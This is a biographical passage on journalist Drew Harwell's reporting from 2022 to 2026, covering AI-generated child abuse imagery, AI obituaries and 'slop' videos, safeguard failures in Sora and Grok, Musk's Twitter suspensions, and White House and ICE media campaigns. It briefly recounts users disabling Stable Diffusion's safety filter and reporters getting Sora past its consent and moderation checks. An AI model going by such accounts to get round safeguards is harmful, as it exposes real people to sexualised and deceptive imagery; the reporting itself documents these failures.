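Harwell's *AI-generated child sex images spawn new nightmare for the web*, published on June 19, 2023, and carried in full by the South African newspaper DFA, reported that child-safety investigators had found thousands of AI-generated sexual images of children on the dark web, which only special browsers can reach. Such images need not show any real person. On one forum with 3,000 members, about 80 percent of respondents to an internal poll said they had used AI to make such images or intended to. The story does not give the number of respondents, so the poll shows interest among active members but not how common the practice was.

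The images can harm real children even when the child in the picture does not exist. Technology companies block abuse material by comparing uploads with a database of known images, and a new image has no match. Investigators must spend time working out whether there is a child to rescue. Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, had also seen abusers train AI tools on photographs of real victims to produce new scenes.

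Much of the argument was about open-source models, which anyone can download and run privately. Experts thought many of the images came from one of these, Stable Diffusion, although this was not always clear from the forums. Its developer, Stability AI, said it banned such images, helped police and had removed explicit material from its training data. But it could not enforce the ban on users' own computers, where they could disable the safety filter. OpenAI ran its image generator, DALL-E, only on its own systems and employed people to monitor its use.

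Justice Department officials told Harwell that the images were illegal even if no real child appeared in them, but they could not name anyone who had been charged with making one. The Supreme Court had struck down parts of an earlier ban on "virtual" child pornography in 2002, and some lawyers thought the law was unclear. By 2025, 38 states had laws on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The story's warning about realism proved correct. In July 2025, researchers described a surge of images and videos nearly indistinguishable from real abuse (Internet Watch Foundation, *A.I.-Generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the internet*, 2025).

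### Obituaries and "AI slop"

In August 2025 Harwell published two stories about ordinary people who were glad to use generative AI. *The rise of AI tools that write about you when you die* described funeral directors asking families whether they wanted AI to write the obituary. An executive at Passare, which sells software to funeral homes, said its tool had written tens of thousands of obituaries in the past few years. FlowingData (2025) quoted that figure, then said it would prefer a badly written tribute from a relative.

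Jeff Fargo, 55, used ChatGPT to write his mother's obituary. He told Harwell that he had "emptied [his] soul into the prompt," according to VICE's *AI Is Now Writing Obituaries*. The obituary described her as an avid golfer known for her kindness and love of dogs, and her friends said it captured her beautifully, according to the extract in Joe.My.God. (2025). Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, objected that leaving such moments to a machine risks a "flattening effect." A traditional obituary is powerful because the reader sees the dead person through the writer's eyes, she said in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *The Rise of AI Tools That Write About You when you die*. Fargo's account suggests that an AI obituary can keep some of the writer's perspective if the relative puts enough into the request.

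In *Making cash off ‘AI slop’*, Harwell (2025) reported on people who mass-produce AI videos. He interviewed a loan officer in Idaho who had made 91 videos in two weeks, mostly fake street interviews, and said he earned about $5,000 a month from TikTok. A Florida student showed him a screenshot of the $886 she or he had made in four days from a video of a fake influencer eating glass fruit. Creators typically use separate tools for the script, images, voices and animation. Some hardly contribute ideas. A man in Phoenix got the idea for his best-known video, of a kangaroo at an airport gate, by asking an AI tool for something that would go viral.

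Most of these incomes are the creators' own figures, and they may not be typical, because a reporter who looks for people with viral videos will not meet many who failed. The costs can also be large. The Phoenix creator said he had earned $15,000 in commissions in three months, but he budgeted about $100 a day for AI fees, or roughly $9,000 over the same period. Jiaru Tang, a researcher who had interviewed creators in China, described more modest work to Harwell, with people putting in two or three hours a night after their day jobs and a few of them making $2,000 to $3,000 a month.

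Platforms were paying for these videos while trying to limit them. YouTube said in July 2025 that it would stop paying for "mass-produced" and "inauthentic" content, but creators could get around the rule by opening new accounts or making slightly different videos. That May, four of the ten fastest-growing YouTube channels relied on AI video, according to an analysis Harwell cited.

### Sora and Grok

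OpenAI released Sora, a social app where AI generates every video, on September 30, 2025. The Post tested its safeguards within days. The Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint of the Post's article, *Everything is fake on Silicon Valley’s hottest new social network* (2025), names no reporters, so it does not show how much of the testing Harwell did. He discussed AI video on Engadget's podcast that month.

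Sora's main safeguard was consent. Users uploaded a short video of their own face, called a "cameo," and chose whether to let no one else, only friends or everyone put them in videos. They could also delete any video in which they appeared. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* describes a second check, in which another AI model examines the finished video and is supposed to block anything that breaks the rules.

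The Post still got Sora to produce videos of real people dressed as Nazi generals, fake footage of John F. Kennedy and convincing scenes from the cartoon *South Park*. Other users found weaknesses in the consent system. The YouTuber Justine Ezarik opened her cameo to everyone and asked people not to abuse it, but an account called "JustineLover" soon posted sexually suggestive videos of her. The account later disappeared, but under Sora's controls Ezarik had to watch for such videos herself.

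OpenAI replied that it banned impersonation and fraud and had added protections against nudity and graphic violence in videos of real people. It would block copyrighted characters only if their owners asked. (The Post disclosed that it had a content partnership with OpenAI.) The tests showed that the safeguards could fail but did not measure how often. Ekō's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist, and harmful content* (2025) found similar weaknesses in November, when the campaign group used teenagers' accounts to generate videos about school shootings and self-harm. That month a nonprofit accused OpenAI of a pattern of rushing out unsafe products, according to Ortutay and O'Brien's *OpenAI accused of ‘consistent and dangerous pattern’ rushing product to market* (2025).

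OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close the Sora app, about six months after launch. Barrington and Farid (2026), in *OpenAI Closing Its One-Stop AI Slop Shop Sora is a Cautionary Tale*, noted that some people at first saw Sora as a threat to established social media. Closing it did not solve the underlying problem, because Google, Meta and others had their own video tools.

Grok, the AI tool on Elon Musk's social network X, had fewer protections for the people in its images. In his August 2025 story on slop, Harwell noted that users had prompted it to make explicit fake videos of Taylor Swift. By the end of the year they were using it to undress women and girls in photographs. In January 2026 Harwell said X had in effect industrialized fake porn.

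The numbers largely support him. One analysis of 24 hours in early January estimated that Grok was producing 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudified" images an hour, or about 160,000 a day. In Harwell's 2018 story, creators on the forum had needed two days to make one video. Some of the Grok images showed people in bikinis, and "porn" is too strong a word for those, but some of the people in them appeared to be under 18. Musk's company xAI answered reporters with an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies." Officials in the European Union, Britain, India, Brazil and several other countries demanded legal or regulatory action.

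### What he has said about AI

Harwell gave his fullest account of his opinions in early 2024, at a Poynter meeting and in a separate interview. Poynter reported that he compared AI to a karaoke machine because "it can be used for good and evil." He urged journalists to try the tools themselves, since AI images, video and audio had become so lifelike that "you can't trust your eyes anymore." That slightly exaggerated the technology of March 2024, when he could still see its "seams," but it fairly describes the videos he wrote about the next year.

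He was more critical of the companies. He argued that governments had largely let the industry police itself, so AI firms had taken everything on the internet to build their systems "because that was legal in their minds." He wanted clearer rules on what was acceptable. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled narrowly for Meta against authors whose books it had used for training, but wrote that AI would badly weaken people's incentive to create things in the traditional way.

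Harwell said he experimented with AI but did not use it to report or write. He did see uses for it in newsrooms, such as translating stories, transcribing podcasts and testing headlines, which the Post already did. He also praised The New York Times for working with an AI company to track a Chinese balloon. (At the same event he defended influencers as serious workers and warned journalists against depending on platforms.)

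His low opinion of AI writing has aged less well. He said that AI could not replicate good journalism because it could not knock on doors, and that its prose tended toward boilerplate. The first point still has force. AI agents can now do much of the searching that led him to the woman in the 2018 video, but she also had to decide to trust a reporter with her story. His second point was about models far weaker than those of late 2026, and the reaction of Fargo's friends suggests that a detailed request could produce moving prose even in 2025. AI can still produce boilerplate, though. Muir's *The rise of the robot eulogisers* quotes AI eulogies full of clichés, including a soul as deep as the seas its owner loved. Those came from paid services that repackage other companies' models, so they are better evidence of what a grieving customer might receive than of what the best models can write.

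He also predicted that people would appreciate human creative work more as they saw more AI material. His own reporting on slop offers little support for this so far. Platforms worried that slop would drive viewers away, but the fast-growing YouTube channels show that many people were happy to watch it.

Harwell has made no known public statement on the long-term risks of AI, including whether people could lose control of advanced systems. Ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of drew harwell* lists his recent interviews, and the episodes about AI cover obituaries, slop and fake video.

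## Platforms, government media and the Post's layoffs, 2022 to 2026

On December 15, 2022, Elon Musk suspended Harwell and several other journalists from Twitter, which he had bought seven weeks earlier. They had reported on an account that tracked Musk's private jet. Musk accused them of doxxing, or publishing someone's private information without permission. He said the account revealed his location in real time and endangered his family, and that reporters who linked to it broke the same rule as the person who ran it.

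That evening Musk joined a live audio discussion on the site, where some of the suspended journalists could still speak. Harwell told him that the reporters had linked to the account while covering it and had not posted his address. Musk soon left, then shut down Twitter Spaces, the audio service, for everyone. He said that Twitter was fixing an old bug. According to a Bloomberg report listed on *Drew Harwell The Washington Post*, NDTV's page of stories by and about Harwell, 40,000 people had been listening.

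The doxxing charge was weak. As Poynter noted, the account used publicly available data, and a plane's flight path shows which airport it landed at, not where its owner lives. Musk had a better case against the account, which Harwell had written about but did not run, because a live feed of one person's flights could help a stalker.

Harwell told Poynter that Musk's takeover made him realize he could not depend on social media for readers forever. He uses a newsletter to send his stories directly to subscribers. He said journalists depended on big companies "that pull the rug out from under us," and he hoped journalists would come to own their work instead.

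### Creators, TikTok and Trump Media

Harwell argued in the Poynter interview that stories about online creators, who earn a living from videos, livestreams or posts, are labor stories, but that news organizations treat them as punchlines. His examples were streamers on Twitch and models on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for sexual content. Many creators work long hours without insurance or sick days in an industry he called "totally unregulated," and becoming a creator is the top career ambition of many young people. Successful creators build a relationship with their audience that survives a move from YouTube to Instagram, and he thought newspapers could learn from that.

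The labor argument fits the people in his 2025 story on AI videos, who worked nights for uncertain pay from platforms that could change the rules. It fits less well for the most successful creators, who may own profitable media companies and employ other people. Some of the creators he covered in 2025 had gained political access that few workers have.

Harwell's reporting on TikTok examined who controls what people can post. In November 2019 he and his Post colleague Tony Romm reported that the app's Chinese managers had often overruled American employees on censorship. Later that month they covered Feroza Aziz, a 17-year-old who began a video as if it were an eyelash tutorial and then asked viewers to research China's detention camps for Muslims. TikTok penalized her, then admitted its mistake and promised to restore access to her account. The company had said its users preferred entertainment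 to political debate.

In March 2022 Harwell and Taylor Lorenz reported that Facebook's parent company, Meta, had paid a Republican consulting firm to turn the public against TikTok. Congress passed a law in April 2024 to ban the app unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The ban took effect in January 2025, but Trump declined to enforce it, and the White House later opened a TikTok account.

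Harwell also returned to covering Trump's businesses. In October 2022 he reported on infighting at Trump Media & Technology Group, which runs the social network Truth Social, using the account of Will Wilkerson, an executive who had complained to the federal securities regulator. In May 2023 Trump Media sued the Post for $3.78 billion over Harwell's article that month about loans to the company from a trust with links to a bank that served the pornography industry.

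### The White House digital team

In 2025 Harwell began covering officials who had adopted the creators' methods. *Inside the White House’s new media strategy to promote Trump as ‘KING’* (Harwell and Ellison, 2025) described how the White House had turned its press office into something close to an influencer business. About a dozen employees, mostly in their 20s and 30s and from outside politics, made memes, graphics and short videos, and needed few approvals to post them. Kaelan Dorr, who ran the team, said this spared them the "analysis paralysis" of other press offices.

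The team relied mainly on speed. Staff known as clippers watched live events and cut out the moments most likely to spread. On the day of Trump's speech to Congress in March 2025, the team's rapid-response account posted 207 times on X, or nearly nine times an hour. It needed only 11 minutes to caption and post a clip of a Fox News commentator praising Trump as a "political colossus."

The reporters' main example began in January, when the actress Selena Gomez posted a video of herself crying about deportations. The White House sent videographers to interview mothers whose children had been killed by undocumented immigrants. It also published a Valentine's Day card threatening deportation and a video of handcuff chains rattling before a deportation flight. The video imitated ASMR, a popular genre of quiet, soothing sounds, and drew more than 100 million views. Dorr said the team had wanted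 to push back "in the harshest, most forceful way possible."

The story is a little misleading about why Gomez deleted her video. She took it down shortly after posting it, without giving a reason, and the Valentine's card did not appear until February 14, so the later posts cannot have caused the deletion. They may still have drowned out her message, which was Dorr's stated aim.

Dorr also said that half of the White House's Instagram views came from people who did not follow the account, which the team took as a sign that it was reaching beyond Trump's base. That is possible, but plenty of Trump's supporters do not follow the account, and people also watch videos that disgust them. Democrats on the Senate Judiciary Committee, for example, shared the deportation video to call it "truly vile."

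The White House was also changing who could question it. It invited podcasters and influencers to apply for press access, and more than 12,000 did. Nearly all of those it chose came from friendly right-wing outlets. One asked whether the administration would keep up its "breakneck" pace, and another whether the media was out of touch about the border. The podcaster Sage Steele asked about banning transgender women from women's sports, and a few hours later she stood behind Trump as he signed an order on the subject.

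Harwell and Ellison relied on public posts and interviews for this story and had no leaked documents. They spoke with people who were proud of the strategy, including Dorr and Trump's former aide Steve Bannon, who said of the team, "They're all offense, all the time." But officials asked the Post to keep the other team members anonymous, partly because they feared a public backlash.

Academics quoted in the story were alarmed. Renee Hobbs, who studies communication at the University of Rhode Island, saw an attempt to replace the mainstream press with a partisan one. A White House spokeswoman described the effort as a way to reach audiences without the media's help.

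### The ICE messages

Nine months later the Post published a story based on thousands of internal messages from the public affairs staff of ICE, the immigration agency whose face searches Harwell had reported on in 2019. People familiar with the discussions supplied the messages on condition of anonymity, and the Post interviewed six current or former officials of DHS, ICE's parent department. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘It’s a war’* reproduces the story. Harwell could see only what the government published when he reported the March story, but this time he and his colleagues could also see what officials had decided to leave out.

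One night in October 2025, an ICE video producer followed agents around Houston as they arrested more than 120 people. DHS had been promoting the slogan "Worst of the Worst," meaning that its agents pursued dangerous criminals, but another producer wrote that these people might not all have criminal histories. The team kept the footage and instead wrote a caption about the danger of "illegal aliens" behind the wheel. One producer proposed country music, but Emily Covington, ICE's assistant director for public affairs, wanted something "more hard-core." They settled on a rap song that the label later said they had no permission to use. The video received more than a million views.

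In May, Covington relayed a White House request to re-edit footage of a deportation flight from Texas so that it did not feature "tons of females". An official answered that a producer would cut the women out. A public affairs officer told the Post that managers would kill an item if the truth of an operation did not match the slogan.

The messages also show the White House directing the team's work. On June 10, during protests in Los Angeles against deportations, an official told the team that the White House wanted to flood social and traditional media with images of ICE arrests nationwide. A deputy to Covington asked whether they had enough material to post every 30 minutes until midnight. ICE's X account, which had posted three times earlier that day, then posted 38 times in 11 hours. Ten days later, one official complained that DHS kept asking for more from a very small staff.

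ICE sent public affairs officers into the field to film material on their phones. DHS hired a lifestyle influencer, a wedding videographer and an actor who had played a "mountain man" on cable television. It also took right-wing influencers along on raids, including Benny Johnson, who wore a Border Patrol vest while filming one at a Walmart near Chicago. In September Covington went on a raid and wrote that she had spotted a Venezuelan man running away and that "we made the arrest." She asked whether he was a known gang member, since he had interesting tattoos. A colleague replied that ICE's files held no evidence that he was.

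Tricia McLaughlin, the DHS spokeswoman, said that the White House had given the department's communications staff "autonomy." That appears to conflict with the message of June 10 and the request about the women. She also said that government lawyers had approved the posts that used copyrighted songs without permission. Even so, at least five videos had disappeared from X after complaints from representatives of Jay-Z, the band MGMT and others. An official said that some federal prosecutors feared the posts would bias juries, but McLaughlin said she had not heard this. She defended the approach, saying that earlier public affairs staff "were irrelevant" and "we've made it matter."

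The sources chose which messages to hand over, so the staff may have mocked immigrants less often than the story suggests. That selection matters less for the editing decisions, because each involves a particular video and a written instruction. McLaughlin said that every organization has conversations it does not expect to become public, and she did not call the messages fake.

The campaign had plainly not won over the public by July 2025. The Post cited a Gallup poll from that month in which a record 79 percent of Americans called immigration good for the country and about 62 percent disliked Trump's handling of it. But the poll came only weeks after the June surge in posts, and its results don't show how much of the response was due to the videos and how much to the raids.

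### The "wartime recruitment" plan

Harwell and Joyce Sohyun Lee next reported on an internal ICE document outlining the agency's plan to spend $100 million on recruitment in one year. In a January 2026 Democracy Now! interview, *ICE “Wartime” Recruiting Effort Targets Gun & Military Lovers*, Harwell said the aim was to hire more than 14,000 people and roughly double the force carrying out deportations.

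Part of ICE's recruitment plan was ordinary advertising on billboards, at bus stops and on social media, along with payments to influencers. More unusually, the agency planned to use geotargeting, which shows ads on the phones of people within a chosen area. It planned to target gun shows, military bases, NASCAR races and UFC mixed martial arts fights. It offered recruits bonuses of up to $50,000 and help with student loans.

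The ads presented the job as a war, with a "sacred duty" to expel "foreign invaders." Some also echoed far-right material. One carried the caption "Which way, American man?", close to the title of a white supremacist book, and another used words from a song popular with neo-Nazis. According to Harwell, DHS replied that critics were grasping at straws and that the resemblance was a coincidence. He accepted that one such slogan might be a coincidence, but said there had been a pattern of songs, phrases and visual styles. The pattern is good evidence that someone making the ads knew the material, but it does not show who approved the ads or why.

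Harwell had weaker evidence about the recruits themselves. He said people inside ICE and DHS constantly told him that the agency was hiring untrained people, and he wondered aloud whether some of them "just want to crack some skulls." The plan shows whom ICE wanted to reach, but a reporter would need personnel records to learn whom it hired. Representative Jamie Raskin had recently asked DHS for such records to find out how many pardoned January 6 rioters it had employed.

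At the end of the interview, the host asked about Nekima Levy Armstrong, whom federal agents had arrested. The real photograph showed her walking upright and composed, but the White House published a version altered to show tears running down her face and did not disclose the change. "It's a lie, basically," Harwell said. He found the image more disturbing than Trump's obviously fake videos, such as one of the president dropping excrement on protesters from a fighter jet, because someone who saw only the official account would have no reason to doubt it. Harwell had written in 2018 about anonymous users who faked images to humiliate women, but this image was published by the government.

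### The layoffs

On February 4, 2026, the Post laid off a third of its staff. It closed its sports section and several foreign bureaus and ended its books coverage. Executive editor Matt Murray called the cuts painful but necessary, the Associated Press reported (Bauder, 2026). The paper had lost an estimated $100 million in 2024, according to Washingtonian. About 250,000 readers had canceled their subscriptions after Bezos stopped the editorial board from endorsing Kamala Harris that autumn.

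Murray told the staff that technology would remain a priority, but the Post laid off technology reporters too. It cut Caroline O'Donovan, who covered Amazon. Roush's *Tiku among the Washington Post layoffs* (2026) reported that the Post had laid off Nitasha Tiku, who wrote about the culture of Silicon Valley. The same day, Roush's *Tech reporter Menn among the Washington Post layoffs* reported that it had also laid off Joseph Menn, who covered hacking and surveillance.

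The evidence conflicts on whether the Post laid Harwell off. Latino USA, which had interviewed him about the ICE messages, added a note that the Post laid him off days after the interview, along with 300 colleagues. But the Post published an article by him the following month. After the United States went to war with Iran on February 28, the White House began posting videos that mixed real missile strikes with clips from video games, sports and action films (Michigan Public, 2026). One video had 58 million views in three days. The Week's *Why is Trump gamifying the war in Iran?* quotes Harwell's Post article on the subject, in which he wrote that the White House was turning the war effort "into a meme campaign."

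Both accounts can be true. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Post Tries to Regroup* (2026), so many of the remaining staff resigned after the cuts that editors began asking laid-off reporters to come back, mostly in March. Under a "delayed layoff," a returning employee would work through July and then leave, unless a suitable job opened. By April 21 the Post had offered this to fifteen newsroom employees in its union and had rehired at least three people full-time. Tiku was among those who had returned. The magazine did not name Harwell, but its list was partial, based on whose work was visible in the paper, and the Post has not published its own. He could also have written the Iran article before his employment formally ended, since laid-off staff were not due to start receiving severance until after April 30.

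The most likely explanation is that the Post laid him off in February but he kept working there for a time. That is an inference from one specific note and one later article. His position in December 2026 is unclear. A delayed layoff would have taken effect in the summer, but the union contract keeps laid-off employees on a rehiring list for a year.

### Honors

Besides his share of the Polk Award, Harwell has received three honors for work in these years. In 2022 he was a finalist for the Livingston Awards, which the University of Michigan runs for journalists under 35. Wallace House's *Announcing the 2022 Livingston Award Finalists* (2022) lists him without a co-author among 20 finalists in national reporting, for work released in 2021. There were more than 450 entries across all categories. Matt Murray, who announced the Post's layoffs in 2026, was one of the national judges and was then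 editor in chief of The Wall Street Journal. Poynter also lists honors for Harwell in the 2023 Best in Business Awards of SABEW, an association of business journalists, and in the 2024 Gerald Loeb Awards, also for business journalism, but does not identify the stories or any co-authors.
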